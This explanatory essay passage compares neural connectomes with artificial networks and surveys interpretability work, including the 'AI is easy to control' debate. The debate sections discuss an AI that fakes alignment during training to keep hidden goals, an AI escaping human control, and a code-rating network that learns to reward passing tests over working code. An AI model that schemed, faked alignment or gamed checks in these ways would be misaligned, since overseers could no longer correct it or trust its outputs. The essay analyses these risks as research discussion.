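The response rule matters too. Suppose that C inhibits B and all the strengths are 1, but C responds only to the part of its input above 1. C then stays silent and B is 1, the same as in the last row. An experimenter would have to make A more active to tell the two circuits apart. If A rises to 2, B rises to 4 − 2 = 2 in the circuit from the last row but stays at 2 − 1 = 1 in the new one. The files include C's threshold, so nobody who has them needs to search for the right experiment.

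*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four units connected in loops with a simple chain. At the moment each responds, the two networks relate input to output in exactly the same way, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment could reveal which network produced it. Recordings of the internal units can also fail to distinguish the two if they miss one unit, but a complete set of weights distinguishes them immediately.

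### Olah's case that artificial networks are easier to study

Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known comparison between the two fields. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he lists six advantages of studying artificial networks:

1. Researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and go back for more.
2. They have the weights as well as the connections.
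3. Many units share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct units to study.
4. They can build an input from random noise by repeatedly adjusting it to activate a chosen unit more strongly. This is called feature visualization.
5. They can silence units, set them to chosen values or edit single connections.
6. Everyone can study exactly the same network.

As a bonus, he adds that the work doesn't require harming animals.

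The third advantage, that reusing weights leaves fewer distinct units to study, has weakened the most since Olah described it. His main example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Its early visual layers have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex, so people could study every unit. Language models also reuse their weights at each position in a text, but they have far more than 1,000 distinct units.

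A unit that responds to pictures of dogs may really detect ears or fur. A similar problem arose in the microprocessor experiment, where transistors seemed tuned to brightness but had no role in setting it. Feature visualization addresses this problem by constructing an image that excites the unit. If the image shows only an eye, the unit is probably responding mainly to eyes. Neuroscientists have similarly built images for an artificial model of a real neuron, but Olah points out that such an image may contain things that excite only the model.

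The sixth advantage lets findings accumulate. Olah and his colleagues all know unit 447 of one InceptionV1 layer as a car detector, and anyone who doubts this can test the same unit. By contrast, a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. To give biology part of this advantage, Boyden and Körding propose recording from a worm and then mapping that same worm.

Olah argues that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to reason their way to understanding, and that they can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights". Of the advantages he lists, however, only the second concerns reading weights, while the first, fourth and fifth concern running the network and experimenting on it. His list is therefore a stronger argument for easy experiments than for reading weights. This fits the history of the worm, whose wiring diagram became useful once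 biologists could use a laser to test hypotheses drawn from it.

He made the case again five years later, in a keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays? (part 1)* (2026), he argued that if people can't understand language models, they probably can't understand brains either. The attendee agreed, but was more interested in worms and doubted that the audience had liked the talk.

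### Reading the weights without running the network

Two recent papers separate the second advantage from the others. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model the weights of a small network as text but no way to run the network. The paper compares this to reading a program rather than watching it run.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) repeated the test on networks that represent simple games. Each network is a list of about 17,000 numbers, which other models had to interpret. The strongest of these models, Astra, reliably worked out the layout of the games, although it could not have seen the networks before. It missed mechanics such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole or what makes the hazards fire. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, found the mole game's three-by-three grid in only three of ten runs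 and never described a game accurately.

Astra's result is impressive, since few people could learn anything from 17,000 numbers alone. Better models may soon work out the games' mechanics too. But these networks are tiny, and the numbers contained everything about the mechanics, so a lack of information cannot explain what Astra missed. The paper concludes that reading weights is a useful first look at a small network but not yet a way to predict what a trained model will do.

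### What the units represent

Voss and colleagues compare weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but which no longer has the programmer's names and comments. Researchers can see every weight and activation, but they still have to work out what the values represent. In the three-unit network, for example, the strengths in the last row of the table make B always equal A, but they don't show whether A stands for the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a French word. In a full network, researchers know what the inputs and outputs are and have to work inwards from them.

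Some units in artificial networks are hard to interpret because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. A well-known unit in InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of activity across many units.

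For example, two units can represent three concepts whose directions are 120° apart:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect X, a later unit multiplies the activity of units 1 and 2 by the two numbers in X's row, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If only X is present, the detectors for X, Y and Z correctly give 1, 0 and 0. If X and Y are both present, the units' activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the detectors give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so X and Y each appear half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts occur at once. Larger networks can fit many more directions that are almost perpendicular, so any two concepts interfere only slightly. Anyone who studied unit 1 alone would find that it responds to X, Y and Z.

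Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running total that passes from layer to layer, but not in the units usually called neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

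*Media Monitor* reports, however, that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because someone can know what most units respond to without knowing how millions of them work together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show how much a unit's apparent meaning depends on the method of analysis, even when the weights are the same. One unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automated description based on what activates the unit does not mention John, and the pattern becomes clear only from what the unit adds to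 the output.

Even if Cammarata is right, people would not learn what the units mean just by opening the file. He and his colleagues found the meanings by feeding text to the networks and testing their guesses. Such methods often resemble those of brain research, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, although researchers have perfect access to a network and very poor access to a brain. A common one, the linear probe, is a simple formula fitted to detect a property of the input from a network's activations, and it is essentially the same as an established method for analyzing brain scans.

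### Which inputs and which computations matter

Exact weights determine what a network does with every possible input, but they do not show which inputs it will receive. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten pieces, so nobody can try them all. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that transformers can behave in new ways outside their training data. An explanation that fits familiar inputs may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones.

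The effect of a single unit can also depend on the input. Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights along each route between two distant units and add up the products, as the linear models of the worm do. This method fails for units in InceptionV1 that detect the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Suppose a texture unit excites one intermediate detector with a weight of 1 and inhibits another with a weight of −1, and both detectors excite the boundary unit with a weight of 1. The products add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so the texture unit seems to have no effect. But if both detectors start at zero, the inhibited one cannot fall any lower, and activating the texture unit raises the boundary unit from 0 to 1. With the same weights, the texture unit lowers the boundary unit's activity if other inputs hold the first detector far below its threshold and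 have already activated the second.

The weights also don't show which computations matter for a given behavior. Large weights are an obvious place to start, but Voss and colleagues also found a long tail of small ones and did not know how much these contributed. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a theoretical worst case in which the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of units, because any combination of them might matter. Twenty units form about a million combinations, and 300 form about 10^90. Even when silencing some units changes a behavior in a specific way, researchers can wrongly attribute that function to those units.

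Real networks seem to be far from the worst case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 units were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in parts of another model each time it ran. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that most units contribute little to any one prediction. But the units that stayed on differed from one word to the next, so the result does not mean researchers can ignore 92% of the network. A small average loss could also hide a large effect on a rare behavior.

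The search is harder in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

### From the weights to a deployed agent

People increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent's behavior depends on its weights, but also on the instructions in its prompt, the results its tools return and any notes it has saved from earlier work, none of which are in the weights file. Two agents with identical weights can behave very differently if only one has read a misleading web page.

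A language model's output also depends partly on chance. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word piece, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Someone who understood the weights perfectly could work out the 1%, but could not predict at which step a mistake would happen.

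Operators can record an AI agent's prompt, tool results, saved notes and sampled words. With that record, they can restore the network to its state at any step and see what it would have done with one sentence removed. Biologists cannot reset a worm to the moment before it turned. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of its context drove its decision. But replay works only after the event, because nobody can log in advance the web pages an agent will read.

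### How much of the connectome's shortfall carries over

Many of the failures with connectomes came at least partly from missing information, such as the signs of the worm's synapses and the chemical signals that travel outside its wiring. Almost none of this information is missing for an artificial network itself, because its files give the sign and strength of each connection and no signals travel outside those connections. The failures with connectomes are therefore weak evidence that people will fail to understand artificial networks. Some information is still missing for a deployed agent, mainly because its future inputs are unknown.

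Artificial networks pose nearly the same problem of interpretation as connectomes. Chalfie's group had to find which 6 of 89 synapses were essential to the worm's escape. Exact strengths would have helped, but they would not have shown which behavior each synapse served. The microprocessor experiment produced misleading results even though no information was missing. Artificial networks are also much larger than the chip or the worm's nervous system, and nobody designed their parts around concepts people already had.

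Fast experiments are the best reason to expect better progress with artificial networks than in biology. Testing a guess took Chalfie's group weeks of laser work, but it takes seconds in an artificial network, and anyone with the same weights file can check the result. Each result, however, applies to one particular set of weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already performs, and that knowing how it learned helps more with changing it. The 50 fly-vision models had the same wiring and training task but reached similar scores with different mechanisms. An explanation of one model may likewise not hold for a newly trained one, so researchers would have to test it again.

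## The argument from white-box access, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AIs will be easier to control than people because developers can read and change everything inside an artificial network. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI group EleutherAI, published the argument that September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), an essay against pausing AI research. She and Pope developed it later that year in *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes that essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* and reports its estimate of a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, is much more pessimistic.

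### The argument

Anyone who raises a child, trains a dog or develops an AI has to notice bad behavior, choose a correction and apply it. Belrose thinks parents do this under terrible conditions. They cannot see which of a child's neurons are firing, have no map of the connections and do not know the strength of any synapse. Brain scanners pick up only coarse traces of activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which sometimes backfire, although most people still turn out reasonably well.

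Belrose calls the brain a black box and an artificial network a white box, because developers have "full read-write access" to the network's internals. The most important use of this access is gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. Developers define a loss, L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and every weight w takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

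new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times, until the loss stops falling.

A network with two weights shows how little understanding this takes. Suppose it rates computer code with the formula

rating = w₁a + w₂b

where a is 1 if the code works, b is 1 if the code passes its tests, and both are otherwise 0. Working code should get a rating of 1 and broken code a rating of 0. In the training examples, code passes its tests only if it works. If both weights start at 0, the loss is the squared error on a piece of working code and η is 0.1, then each weight rises to 0.2 after one step and 0.32 after two. Both settle at 0.5, which gives every training example the right rating. The developer never had to know what either weight was for.

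Belrose argues that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because the calculation includes everything inside the network that affects its output. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its operators, training would almost surely make such planning less likely, since it would not help the AI earn better ratings and gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that works. Belrose also cites animal reward systems, which change brain circuits directly by simple rules and, in people, reliably produce empathy for friends and parental instincts. Developers can use much more sophisticated reward signals than a genome can encode.

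Belrose and Pope add that developers can reset an AI's memory after every experiment. Developers can therefore run exactly the same test with and without a change to the network, and the AI cannot adapt to being tested. Belrose and Pope also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next.

### Changing a network without explaining it

There are two separate claims about white-box access: that it could help people shape what a network does, and that it could help them understand how the network does it. Critics at first addressed the second claim when they should have addressed the first. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, wrote that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope was arguing that directly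 optimizing a system's internals gives better control than working from outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works.

Belrose's first essay had invited the misreading by saying that people can "analyze and manipulate" networks however they want at essentially no cost. A reader objected that a trained network is like a program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation, and that researchers spend months analyzing small parts of one. Belrose answered that the claim about cost referred to running a gradient-based optimizer, which should be enough for good alignment (making an AI that tries to do what people want), and called interpretability work "icing on the cake". The reader then argued that being adjustable and being understandable are different properties, giving as examples a sealed box with many knobs on the outside, which is easy to adjust but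 opaque, and a simple thermostat with a broken dial, which cannot be adjusted but which anyone can understand after a 30-second explanation.

The history of connectomes is relevant mainly to understanding a network. The biologists who mapped the worm's wiring wanted to explain its behavior, and they could not reset its synapses. Their difficulties don't cast doubt on whether gradient descent can shape a network. It clearly can, since language models follow instructions even though nobody can trace those instructions through their weights.

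Their experience is more relevant to people who expect access to bring understanding, such as Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho calls a deep understanding of language models "very, very possible" and contrasts researchers' perfect access to a network with the effort neuroscientists spend on learning what a single neuron does. The worm's wiring diagram also raised hopes in 1986, when, according to The Transmitter, many people hailed it as a blueprint for the flow of signals. But that map lacked the signs and strengths of the connections, which Ho's company can read from a file, so the disappointment does not show that Ho is wrong.

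### Would full access to a brain be enough?

Belrose and Pope claim that if people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, optimization algorithms could calculate the exact changes to its synapses that would produce a desired change in behavior.

One difficulty is that backpropagation needs equations connecting every synapse to the behavior. Researchers can get these from an artificial network's files, but they have no equivalent for a brain. Without the equations, an experimenter would have to alter each synapse slightly and observe the effect on behavior. At one synapse per second, a single pass through the human brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about three million years. Byrnes writes that nobody could run gradient descent on a whole mouse brain even if they could measure and manipulate all its neurons.

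Belrose and Pope could fairly answer that observing "everything" includes learning the rules by which neurons work, so that the calculation could run on an accurate simulation. Their claim then depends on learning those rules, which worm biologists have been trying to do for decades. The worm model from Creamer's group could supply such gradients for activity in the head, but it was fitted to immobilized worms, so it would not show how to change what a crawling worm does.

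The other difficulty would remain even with a perfect simulation. An optimizer needs to be told what behavior is desired, usually through examples, and many different internal states can fit the same examples. A commenter in the online debate about the essay made this objection, pointing out that the word "desired" hides most of the problem. The code-rating network shows why:

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Weights after training | Errors in training | Rating of broken code that passes its tests |
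|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | None | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | None | 1 |

Only the network in the second row has learned to rate code by whether it works. The network in the third row rates code only by whether it passes the tests, but gradient descent doesn't change it because its loss is already zero. The calculation has full access to the network and uses the second weight at every step, but the examples produce no change in that weight.

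Only one result in the connectome record bears on shaping. Some of the 50 trained models of fly vision had motion detectors that preferred the wrong direction, yet scored almost as well as the realistic models, although their builders could read and change every number in them. A good score can therefore leave open whether a dangerous mechanism remains, but this result does not show that one would survive in the same way.

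Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, applies the objection to goals. An AI that wanted something unrelated to human welfare, and understood that it was in training, would have good reason to score well. Gradient descent would then improve the AI's ability to score well without any pressure to change its goals. Samin also doubts that controllable AIs can control each new generation, because a weaker system may not be able to judge the plans of a much stronger one.

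Belrose replies that talk of "internalizing" a goal makes alignment seem harder than it is. Internalizing a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how networks generalize, and researchers already know a fair amount about that. Pope gives a reason to expect them to generalize well. Training favors short chains of computation because they constrain fewer of a network's weights. An AI that first consults a hidden goal and then works out how to please its trainers would need a longer chain, so if Pope is right, honest solutions have an advantage. But this argument doesn't help with the code-rating network, where the good and bad solutions are equally simple.

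Access does make a known problem easy to fix. One training example of broken code that passes its tests would push w₂ to 0 and w₁ to 1 from any starting point. But the developer must first think of that example, or find w₂ and work out that b stands for passing the tests. Developers can therefore shape a network with little understanding of it only when they can foresee the situations that matter. Soares and Samin think the most important situation is one in which a very capable AI has a real chance to escape human control, and that developers cannot convincingly fake it in a test.

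Understanding a network can also make changes to it more precise. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes how researchers blinded a game-playing network to one kind of enemy by turning off some of its internal features, while leaving its other skills intact.

### Whether the argument covers other kinds of AI

Byrnes's main technical complaint is that the essay assumes future AIs will resemble today's language models. He expects the most powerful ones to learn more like brains, changing their own weights as they work. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning process erasing it, which suggests to him that the argument about secret plans fails for at least some learning systems. He guesses that brains edit desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent.

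Exact repetition would also be less useful for an AI that keeps learning, because reading the morning newspaper would change the weights that developers had tested. Belrose answers that developers can include this learning in their experiments and watch how the AI changes in different environments. Kaj Sotala, another participant in the discussion, adds that someone who had studied him closely for a year would not lose all that knowledge when he read a newspaper. Byrnes accepts that one newspaper would probably be harmless, but he expects future AIs to keep learning new jobs indefinitely, so he thinks the right comparison is with how a person's values change over years.

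Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models and says it holds wherever developers align an AI by directly optimizing its internals. Belrose and Byrnes have not settled this disagreement. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes was still discussing why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to human-level AI.

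The comparison with human upbringing is also weaker than it looks. Byrnes attributes people's kindness mostly to evolved drives and much less to parenting. He suspects that the drives behind compassion could be written in a few hundred lines of simplified code, but nobody knows what those lines are. Developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which reflect adult preferences. An adult's sense of humor, for example, is very different from the innate mechanism that makes a baby laugh. Byrnes allows that ratings may still be a good basis for training, but the success of innate drives is not evidence that they are.

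### How long understanding might take

Soares agrees that access to the weights is a reason for hope, and that "artificial neuroscience" has large advantages over the biological kind. He expects researchers to work out what happens inside AIs eventually. But he worries that interpretability is slow, and that researchers will learn from it how to make AIs more capable before they learn how to make them safe. He also points out that first theories often fail outside the conditions they were tested in, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies. Physicists could correct Newton's theory, but there may be no second attempt if a first theory of AI cognition fails on a system that can overpower people.

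Byrnes tried to set out what both sides should accept. Developers can view every weight and activation in a language model and can run gradient descent on it, which is impossible with a brain. But finding a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt rather than "banana" might take decades of work. Engineers could explain an airplane's odd behavior much sooner, and the programmers of an operating system could often explain its odd behavior in minutes. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone is enough to justify optimism or pessimism, and would like people to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box".

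Several people thought that decades was too long an estimate. In 2023, Sotala guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than ten years, provided that developers did not keep switching to designs that work in entirely different ways. Another commenter suggested that the training data might be explanation enough, if many examples pushed the model towards "apple" and there was a sensible reason why the data contained them. This would explain how the habit arose, much as Lillicrap and Kording recommend, but it would not show which internal change would remove it.

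*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay, argues that artificial networks made of matrices are the easiest to interpret of the known routes to general intelligence. In a system built from physical artificial neurons, even reading the strength of a synapse might be a huge task. The essay attributes most of the difficulty of interpreting networks to what they learn. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, would have to represent a great deal about the world, and its internals would be hard to understand whatever their form.

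That seems right and is a good argument against waiting for a more transparent kind of AI, but it gives no reason to expect that people will understand the present kind soon. The essay acknowledges that researchers had not explained the vast majority of weights in large models. It compares the matrices to the tables of planetary positions that Tycho Brahe compiled in the sixteenth century, which looked bewildering until Johannes Kepler found the laws behind them. But as Lewicki's similar comparison suggests, records are not enough without the right concept, since Kepler needed the idea of an ellipse as well as the tables.

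### Connectomes in the AI debate

Belrose lists the lack of a connection map among the reasons the human brain is a black box. This is probably one of the less important reasons, because biologists had the worm's map for decades and still could not predict most of its behavior. The missing synaptic strengths, and the inability to change them at will, matter more to Belrose's argument.

Some months before the exchange with Belrose, Byrnes argued in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) that a map of the cortex would mostly record the results of learning, like the weights of a trained network, and would reveal the learning method only indirectly. He expected much more from maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he believed hundreds of specialized circuits produce innate drives. He hoped researchers would work out how these circuits create social instincts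 before anyone could copy the cortex's way of learning, because otherwise people might build brain-like AIs without knowing how to make them compassionate.

He does not think a map would be enough, because researchers would still have to interpret it and do follow-up experiments. He thinks it would be more useful if it also showed which cells make and detect neuropeptides. He is more doubtful about emulating a whole brain, because a connectome omits gene activity, signals outside the synapses and the brain's non-neuronal cells. He therefore expects Eon, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, to have trouble turning a map into a working simulation, though he supports its mapping work.

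Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want maps of the deep brain. The cubic millimetres of mammalian cortex mapped so far leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and mapping those structures might suggest better reward functions for AI. They say that present methods train a model's outward behavior and seem to leave its internal drives alone. Belrose could reasonably object that gradient descent changes the internals directly. But it changes them only as far as the score requires, so a drive that never lowers the score could survive, as the weight on passing tests did.

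Both proposals still require explanation. To copy a drive from a map of the hypothalamus, a developer would need to know which circuits produce it and what they compute. Decades of experiments have answered those questions for only some of the worm's 302 neurons.

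## How much full access has explained in artificial networks, 2020 to 2026

### A network that adds

Belrose and Pope's argument was about changing networks, and didn't address how much people can understand about a network when they can read all of it. For a few very small networks, they can understand nearly everything. The best-known example does modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a count that starts again at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

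The network was a small transformer with one attention step followed by 512 units, called neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right without being told how to add.

Nanda and colleagues found its method in the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and checks which answer fits the total. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is called the frequency, and it is the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. The attention step and the neurons then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

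cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

From these values, the final weights give every possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. For 100 + 50, the right answer and one wrong answer compare as follows if all five count equally:

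| Frequency | Score of 37 (right) | Score of 45 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, an error of 8 turns the angle by 8 × 14 = 112 parts out of 113. That is almost a full circle, so 45 looks right, but frequencies 35 and 52 show that it is wrong.

The group tested this account by substituting it for parts of the network. A simple formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons. When the group replaced those neurons' activity with the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the parts of the output the account leaves out were slightly harmful.

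This explanation passes the test from the first section about as well as any in this field. It also let Nanda and colleagues trace a new ability that was forming before the network's scores improved. Accuracy on new sums stayed low for thousands of training steps, then rose suddenly at around step 10,000. By tracking the five frequencies during training, the group found that the network had memorized its examples by about step 1,400, then gradually built the trigonometric method over the next 8,000 steps. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. Even with this understanding, the group had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

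The work took a lot of manual effort, even though the network performed only one task. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks.

### The right concept and the wrong one

The explanation also depended on looking for frequencies. Similar networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks were readable, and had seemed otherwise because researchers analyzed them with mathematics suited to addition.

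The trick is to write each number as a power. If the count starts again at 7, the powers of 3 produce every number from 1 to 6:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. The network had learned the equivalent method for 113, turning multiplication into addition. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered and the neurons fell into clear groups. This closely resembles the case of the microprocessor, which is easy to explain for anyone who knows to look for adders.

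Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues in which some networks learned to add by an alternative method nicknamed "pizza", and one network could run several methods in parallel. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, as with the 50 models of fly vision.

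Researchers can also find a pattern where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis ran so many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, which is also the purpose of a null wiring in connectome research. The account of the adding network is fairly safe from this problem, because the network still worked when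 researchers replaced most of its neurons with the computation the account describes.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Nobody has an account like this of a whole language model, so researchers usually try to explain one answer at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread) and applied it to simple behaviors of an 18-layer model.

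The researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. Its units, called features, are meant to stand for one concept each, which avoids superposition (several concepts sharing the same neurons). Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers then hold attention fixed at the values the original model computed. *Paper of the Day*, a set of notes on the method, explains that this makes the interactions between features linear. Each feature's effect on another is then its activity multiplied by a fixed number. The researchers draw all these effects as arrows between features in a diagram called an attribution graph.

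Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model answers "Austin". It might have memorized a link between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state on the way. With invented numbers, the arrows that lead to "Austin" could look like this:

| Source | Contribution to the score of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| A "Texas" feature, activated by the word "Dallas" | 3 |
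| A "name a capital" feature, activated by the word "capital" | 2 |
| The word "Dallas" directly | 1 |

In this case the model did both, but relied more on working out the state. According to the graph, silencing the "Texas" feature will halve the score, and activating a "California" feature in its place may produce "Sacramento". Researchers have to check such predictions in the original model, because the graph describes only the replacement model.

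Arora and colleagues studied how a model answers questions of this type by examining its own neurons, without training a second network. They found small groups of neurons that carried out single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering the activity of those groups. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real and not an artifact of the replacement model.

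According to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, circuit tracing gives satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. Its graphs can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because attention is held fixed. They are also harder to read when a feature prevents an answer. Anthropic writes in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. A quarter is a respectable start for systems this complicated, but the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and each graph covers a single prompt.

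An account that covered every prompt would have to come from the weights, which can be misleading even when researchers know what the features mean. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a model passes its many features through a much smaller number of shared channels, so unrelated features end up connected. In the earlier example of three concepts that shared two units, the connection from concept X to the detector for Y is −0.5, although nothing in the task relates X to Y. Researchers at Anthropic had already found that many connections in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went unused over millions of word pieces because the two features were never active together. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to study such connections individually. The worm's map poses a similar problem, since most of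 the touch neurons' synapses did not matter for the escape.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. In 2025 OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This leaves a person far fewer routes to trace. About 62 billion routes lead back from one neuron through four layers if every neuron has 500 inputs, but only 81 if every neuron has three.

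OpenAI's researchers could isolate small circuits for simple coding tasks in these models, often with neurons that stood for recognizable concepts. Setting more of a model's weights to zero made it easier to read but less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest open models have trillions of weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts a viewer for the Python model, with a warning to be careful when using it for research because the work is not fully validated.

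The approach fits the connectome findings, since the fly's sparse wiring ruled out far more explanations than the worm's dense wiring. But developers can still choose an unreadable network if it works better than a readable one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that it saw no signs of such techniques becoming efficient enough for the most capable models.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

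The methods above try to avoid interpreting individual neurons, because most researchers had given up on that by 2023. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In the company's study of a small one-layer model, a rater scored how interpretable each neuron was, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

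Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field gave up too early. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron halves (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main function. In those audits, about another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

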